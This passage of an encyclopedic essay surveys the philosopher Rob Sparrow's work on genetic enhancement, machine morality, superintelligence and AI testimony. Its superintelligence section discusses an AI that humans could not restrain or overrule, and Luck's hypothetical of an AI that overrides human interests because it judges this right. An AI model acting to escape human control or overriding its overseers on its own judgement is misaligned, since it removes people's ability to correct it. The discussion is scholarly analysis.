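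Harris (2011), in *Sparrows, hedgehogs and castrati*, replied that a world without men would be worse for everyone and would threaten the species. In *Fear of a Female Planet* (2011), Sparrow answered that a couple chooses between a boy and a girl in the world as it is, and their choice has almost no effect on the ratio of the sexes. He added that Harris was now asking parents to have the children society needed, as the old eugenicists had done. Sparrow's reply convincingly answers Harris's argument about an all-female world.

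Harris's better defence was that he found it perplexing to decide which sex has the better life. Length of life is, after all, only one part of welfare. Sparrow replied that disability scholars had said the same about disabled people's lives, and that Harris had readily ranked those lives. In a second reply, Harris complained that Sparrow had simply restated his view at length. The philosopher Paula Casal also defended enhancement against Sparrow. In *Sexism and human enhancement* (2013), he accused her of paying too little attention to the history of eugenics. She devoted most of her response, *Reform, not destroy* (2013), to him.

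Sparrow's arguments are not entirely consistent. In two 2011 articles he drew opposite conclusions from the case for enhancement, saying in one that it would have parents in Australia choose boys and in the other that it would have them choose girls. The two claims cannot both be true, although either would be awkward for his opponents. In 2005 he used the difference between men and women to question whether we know where normal ends, but against Harris he used it to argue that we cannot do without the idea of the normal. By 2011 he was calling normal human capacities the only plausible place to stop enhancing people. He therefore needs an account of the normal that is firm enough to limit enhancement but does not make deafness something to eliminate. In 2010 he had conceded that it is hard to explain why normal functioning should matter morally.

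### Last year's children

Sparrow's later argument against enhancement accepts its supporters' optimism about the technology. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) assumes that enhancements would improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so the best available would look clunky within five years. Unlike a phone, an enhancement made by choosing an embryo cannot be replaced later. Some brain implants might also work only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, as with cochlear implants, while the brain is still adaptable.

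At present, people spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others. Sparrow thought rapid progress might reduce this to two or three years in their early twenties, after which ever more capable younger people would overtake them. He called this an "enhanced rat race". Free enhancements for everyone would not end it, because the state would have to update the whole population every few years. He concluded that it might be rational to want a ban on enhancements that did more harm through competition than good. People born a few years apart might also differ so much in ability that they struggled to understand one another, a new form of the group difference that was a theme of his doctorate.

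Sparrow admitted that the argument fails if progress is slow, since older people already give way gradually to younger ones. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he said he was sceptical of claims that technology improves exponentially. He assumed rapid progress for the sake of argument because, without it, there was little reason to debate genetic enhancement now.

That article is about how gene editing would change people's understanding of themselves. Children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better genes still. Sparrow distinguished becoming obsolete in this way from growing old, which happens to everyone in the same way. Things become obsolete only when progress towards some goal produces better versions of them, which is normally true of products. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argued that enhancement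 would blur the line between people and products. In a passage that BioEdge quoted, he predicted that we would come to see ourselves as "manufactured things to be improved upon in future iterations".

In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu answered with an example about lifespan. He imagined that gene editing could let him live to 160 instead of 80, and let people conceived ten years later live to 320. He would be "furious" if a government denied him the extra 80 years to spare him the thought that others would live longer. He added that a person is not her genes, and that parents can edit an embryo and still treat the resulting child as an end in herself. He thought worries about obsolescence came from envy, and that society should try to reduce the envy instead of banning the enhancement.

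He also proposed a law against freezing embryos for long periods. If Jonny's parents could have kept him as a frozen embryo for ten years and then given him a longer life, he might complain that they had not waited. Under such a law, waiting would have meant having a different child, Wilma, so Jonny would have lost nothing by their decision not to wait.

Savulescu's example is persuasive about long life, which is worth having however long other people live. It is less persuasive about abilities that people want partly to get ahead of others. His law would deal with Jonny's regret, but it would not stop Wilma from taking Jonny's job.

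Other philosophers were divided. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agreed that supporters of enhancement had to address the problem. Schaefer, in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, challenged the assumption of rapid progress. Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, looked to legal and economic measures that would keep people equal. Riddle and Butler objected that people, unlike their traits, cannot be obsolete, because they have moral standing apart from any purpose they serve. That is true, but people might still come to feel obsolete, which was a large part of Sparrow's worry.

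### Fellowships and posts at Monash

The ARC also funded some of this work through a Future Fellowship worth $561,000, which it awarded Sparrow in 2010 for a project on the ethics of genetic technologies in a "pluralist society". Sources give different dates for the fellowship. Sparrow's research page lists 2011 to 2014, and an undated biography of him lists 2010 to 2015. Monash University's *A new ethics for the development and application of genetic technologies* lists 1 February 2011 to 31 December 2016, and two amounts of funding that total $561,069. The 2016 end date may reflect an extension.

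The year of his promotion to professor is also uncertain. A 2012 report gives his title as "Dr", and by 2016 he was a professor. The working-paper versions of his 2010 article on implants and his 2011 reply to Harris already list him as professor, but he may have added the title when he posted them online. By September 2018, according to ACOLA's *Professor Rob Sparrow* (2018), he was a professor in Monash's philosophy programme and an adjunct professor in its bioethics centre.

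He was also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Electromaterials Science, whose page on him lists him in its ethics, policy and public engagement programme. In related work, he and Katrina Hutchison published papers in 2016 and 2018 on the ethics of pacemakers and of maintaining artificial organs. In 2015, Sparrow had named artificial organs as an enhancement that people might find hard to update.

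Sparrow held visiting fellowships at Kyoto University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the National University of Singapore. The Kyoto fellowship came from the Japanese Society for the Promotion of Science, and Monash University dates the award to January 2014.

From 2017 to 2020 he contributed to another ARC project, worth $215,000, on the law and ethics of genetic changes that children can inherit. One such change is mitochondrial donation, in which doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, so that the mother does not pass on mitochondrial disease. In 2021 Sparrow and eight colleagues made a submission to the parliamentary inquiry into Maeve's Law, the bill to permit the technique in Australia. He is now one of more than 30 chief investigators in MitoHOPE, a programme running from June 2023 to May 2029 to introduce mitochondrial donation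 there. Savulescu is an associate investigator.

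## Artificial intelligence and robots in society, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 Sparrow wrote less about weapons and more about machines that ordinary people might encounter. His articles, many written with colleagues, covered topics including driverless cars, sex robots, smart speakers, medical software and poultry farms. In broader work on AI, he argued that a machine cannot be moral, that a superintelligent machine would leave people unfree even if it were benevolent, and that a machine cannot vouch for the information it gives us.

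### Can a machine be moral?

AI systems will sometimes face moral choices that their designers did not foresee, so some engineers propose building ethics into them, perhaps by programming them with principles from moral philosophy or training them on examples of human judgement. Sparrow had dismissed this idea for weapons in his 2010 interview and again in "Robots and Respect". In *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021), he rejected it for machines in general. He relied on Raimond Gaita, who had taught him in seminars at the University of Melbourne and whose account of persons he had used in the triage test. Sparrow wrote that he was not sure how much he had added to Gaita's arguments.

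His main example concerns Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. A friend recommends an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of experts. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

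Sparrow compared Adam, who consults an app about a moral dilemma, with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles seem sensible, but Adam seems shallow. Brian can tell himself that he was not at fault if the mortgage app is wrong, but if Adam comes to think that he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for what he did, whatever the app advised. Sparrow concluded that anyone competent could solve Brian's problem for him, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. He did not think this made ethics a matter of opinion, because Adam cannot make his choice right just by approving of it.

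Sparrow saw nothing wrong with people asking each other for moral advice, but he thought its value depends on who gives it. Words that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when they come from a woman who has had to make the same decision about her own father. Her moral authority comes from the life she has led, and her face and tone of voice help to show that she means what she says. A machine has no such life, so it can advise Adam only as a book can. For the same reason, Sparrow denied that any collection of moral judgements could teach a machine ethics.

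He also argued that a machine's choices are not dilemmas for it, because it cannot feel remorse. Nobody could tell whether a machine's remorse was real or pretended, as with the filing cabinet in his paper on the triage test.

He concluded that people do all the ethics when they design and use AI. If a moral question arises that they could not anticipate, the designer, the user or both "will become responsible" for whatever the machine does. This is surprising, because he had argued in "Killer Robots" that neither the programmer nor the officer could fairly be blamed for such a choice. The two papers are consistent only if he meant that these people will have to answer for the machine whether or not that is fair, which is close to the strict liability he had recommended in 2010.

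Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changed the example so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam agonizes, runs short of time and considers tossing a coin. Hal infers from its data that he needs help and offers advice. On reflection, Adam agrees that Hal is best placed to advise him and accepts that the decision is still his. Gogoshin thought no one would criticize this Adam. Gogoshin also pointed out that most wrongdoing comes from failings such as selfishness and weakness of will, so a machine that reliably followed its own good advice might behave better than people. Remorse may be part of how human morality works without being necessary for every moral agent.

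The new example is more sympathetic mainly because Adam now takes the decision seriously, as Sparrow had asked of him. Hal's advice is also less useful than it looks, because Adam wants to know what he should choose and Hal predicts what he would choose. If Adam tends to put his own comfort first, the prediction will reflect that. The point about remorse is harder to answer. We may need remorse in anyone we blame or forgive, but a hospital that uses software to weigh false alarms against missed cancers mainly needs the software to weigh them well.

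Graff observed in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) that critics such as Sparrow do not always make clear whether they deny only that machines can be full moral agents, or also that machines can reliably act as morality requires. Sparrow accepted that designers can build machines whose choices have better consequences and show people more respect, so his argument supports the first denial much better than the second.

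Research on language models supports part of Sparrow's doubt about machines' reports. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced small models' statements about their own consciousness back through their training. Their denials came largely from a small set of example dialogues, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Šekrst concluded that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to have it.

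But Šekrst also described how researchers could get better evidence. They would change a known internal state, keep the question the same, and see whether the machine's report changed to match. In one experiment that Šekrst cited, this worked about 20% of the time, with inserted concepts rather than feelings. Such experiments are far from detecting remorse, but they give a reason to question Sparrow's claim that no study of a machine's behaviour or structure could remove the doubt.

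### Superintelligence and freedom

In December 2020 Sparrow reviewed *The Precipice*, in which the Australian philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity does too little to prevent its own extinction. The review, *Defending the far future* (Sparrow 2020), praised the book's range and called it a "clarion call", noting that governments had ignored decades of warnings about pandemics and global heating. But Sparrow worried that a focus on extinction would distract people from lesser disasters. Ord thought even 20°C of warming was unlikely to wipe out humanity, which Sparrow found "small comfort". Sparrow also thought Ord's reasoning risked implying, despite Ord's denial, that we should abandon present concerns for the sake of people in the distant future.

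On AI, Sparrow thought Ord lacked the courage of his convictions. Ord wanted developers to proceed with caution and doubted that a ban would work, because a few rogue actors could defeat it. Sparrow replied that such actors could defeat regulation too, whenever it got in the way of profit or national interest. This is a good reply to someone who prefers regulation, but it does not show that a ban would work. Sparrow himself had warned in 2009 that engineers could develop software for robotic weapons out of inspectors' sight.

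He went further in "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2023). Many people who fear a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, hope to solve the "Friendly AI" problem by making sure it cares about human interests. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow struggled to decide whether superintelligence was likely, but he assumed it was possible and asked whether being a well-treated pet would be good enough. "Benevolence is not enough", according to the summary of his talk *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, posted online in February 2024.

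The argument uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if somebody could stop them at will from doing what they want, even if nobody ever does. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that those affected have no control over the interference. On this view, a horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to restrain it, so people would keep their liberties only as long as it let them.

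Sparrow considered several ways out:

- The AI might interfere only when this was good for us. A dictator who does the same is still a dictator.
- It might consult us and carry out our wishes, as a democratic government should. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence.
- Its designers might make it incapable of wanting to harm us. Sparrow doubted that they could, and thought it unclear whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Its fixed idea of our interests might also come to differ from our own.

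He also used Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass when they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it. Sparrow concluded that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied by applying Sparrow's reasons to God instead of the machine. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. Luck found that each reason still applied, so anyone who accepts them should hope that God does not exist. To avoid this conclusion, Luck questioned whether we should want to be as free as possible.

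Luck imagined a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten it. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and the aliens die. In the other, the AI can, and it saves them. Luck thought the second future better, although its AI dominates us. He concluded that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as possible under a power that would interfere only when it was right to. He compared such a power to that of parents over children.

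The example of the aliens does show that freedom can matter less than something else. Sparrow had already allowed that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as we recognized what we were giving up. Luck's proposal also requires a machine that interferes only for the right reasons, and people who cannot overrule it have no remedy if it is mistaken. Luck was not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. The comparison with God is also limited because it leaves out the decision about whether to build the machine.

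*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's theory in a similar way. We can tolerate an independent central bank partly because legislators can change its mandate. If an AI dominates us because it is far more capable than we are, redesigning the institutions around it will not help, and a legal right to overrule it is worthless if we cannot use that right in practice. This is a good answer to the view that formal human oversight would keep us free.

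Sparrow's warning is in some tension with his other work, because Pettit's theory is about being subject to somebody's will, and Sparrow had spent two decades doubting that machines could have an inner life like people's. He was arguing from his opponents' assumptions, so he did not contradict himself. But anyone who shares his doubts should worry more about the companies that own the machines, and he remarked that some funders of Friendly AI research already had vast power over their users.

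### Can a machine give its word?

In 2021 Sparrow said that machines cannot "stand behind" moral advice. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), he and Gene Flenady, also a philosopher at Monash, extended the point to every statement a machine produces. They began from the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do, and added the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language.

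Brandom holds that making a claim is an action. A speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for defending it with reasons and commits herself to whatever follows from it, including what she should do. His example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to leave. The child has said the words but cannot really mean them. If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and machines cannot take responsibility, then machines cannot assert anything.

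Brandom also describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows how reliable the parrot is can conclude that a red object is nearby, as she could from a photocell reading. But the parrot has not told her so, because it cannot defend the claim or draw conclusions from it. Sparrow and Flenady thought AI outputs were like these squawks, and gave us reasons to believe something only if a person vouched for them. Usually somebody has already vouched for them, so we do not notice that we are relying on a human being.

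This produces a "testimony gap" that matches the responsibility gap. If nobody vouches for the machine, its output is worthless as evidence. If we insist that somebody vouch for it, we may blame that person for claims she could not check. When a claim proves false, she can protest that it came from the machine, but this may only excuse her and does not justify the claim.

Sparrow and Flenady did not think people should stop using AI. In their view, a community can decide who is qualified to vouch for a machine, and that person need not understand everything about how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found it reliable over time. Some uses require more. For example, a police force that relies on software to justify arrests in an over-policed minority must also defend its treatment of that minority. They thought the gap could only be "plastered over",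 because any community may later discover that its trust was misplaced.

Sparrow and Flenady acknowledged that a 2021 book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever takes the opposite view of whether AI outputs have meaning, but they deferred a reply. *AI assertion* sets a different test for a speaker: the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. If it counts as a sanction when users stop trusting a system or its developers retrain it, a machine might make assertions without being able to suffer. Sparrow would not regard either as punishment. But we hold companies to their statements even though a company has no face and feels no remorse. He and Flenady could answer that there are people behind a company's words, and that they are asking for the same behind a machine's.

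Their case is weaker on understanding. In a footnote they granted that ChatGPT can report that a red thing is coloured and is not green, but objected that it cannot stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars, which the paper mentions in its first paragraph, do stop at red lights. The argument therefore depends on responsibility, as they go on to say in the footnote. In practice, following it requires little that a careful user of any instrument would not already do. It is most useful when the machine is wrong and everyone involved says they only passed on its answer.

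### Teachers, soldiers and the look of robots

Sparrow and Flenady also published two papers in 2025 against using generative AI to teach university students. In "Bullshit universities" they argued that teachers are role models as well as sources of information, and that it is naive to expect universities to use AI to assist teachers without also replacing them. Sparrow had made the same prediction about cleaners in aged care. The other paper, "Cut the Bullshit", argued that generative AI is neither a collaborator nor a tutor. The testimony argument suggests one reason, which is that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for its explanation when a student asks why she should believe it.

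Military writers often compare a team of soldiers and machines to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. In "Minotaurs, not centaurs" (2023), Sparrow and Adam Henschke expected that the machines would more often direct the soldiers, making the team more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Sparrow and Flenady later noted that an AI that only lists targets is no less troubling than one that fires, if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list.

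In "Robotics has a race problem" (2019), Sparrow turned to the appearance of social robots, starting from research suggesting that people attribute race to humanoid robots. Most of these robots are white, so their designers could be accused of racism. But a robot servant that people saw as Black or Asian might represent people of those races as slaves. He thought designers could avoid both problems only by building robots to which people would struggle to attribute any race. In 2023 he and two colleagues asked whether robots have a sex.

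### Current projects

Sparrow listed his post at ADM+S, in full the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, in papers of 2023 and 2025. He has also led or joined several projects on particular uses of AI, for which Monash University gives these dates:

| Project | Sparrow's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical issues of AI and robots in agriculture | Leader | July 2022 to June 2026 |
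| Ethical impact of software that selects medication for adults newly diagnosed with epilepsy | Leader | April 2023 to April 2026 |
| Randomized trial of an AI mammogram reader in breast cancer screening | Chief investigator | July 2023 to July 2027 |

The farming project followed papers on robotics, machine learning and data in agriculture that he and Mark Howard wrote in 2019 for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. One article from 2024 is about automated poultry farms and pandemic influenza. The drug company Eisai funded the epilepsy project. H. Frazer leads the mammogram trial, which has 11 other chief investigators.

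In 2010 Sparrow forecast that robots would matter little in daily life for the foreseeable future. By 2025 he and Flenady were writing that many people in industrialized countries dealt with AI every day and that driverless vehicles were appearing on the roads. Much of that AI is software without a robotic body, so the forecast was less wrong about robots than it would have been about AI in general. Sparrow still works on robots, and in 2026 he co-authored a study of legged robots in *Science Robotics*.
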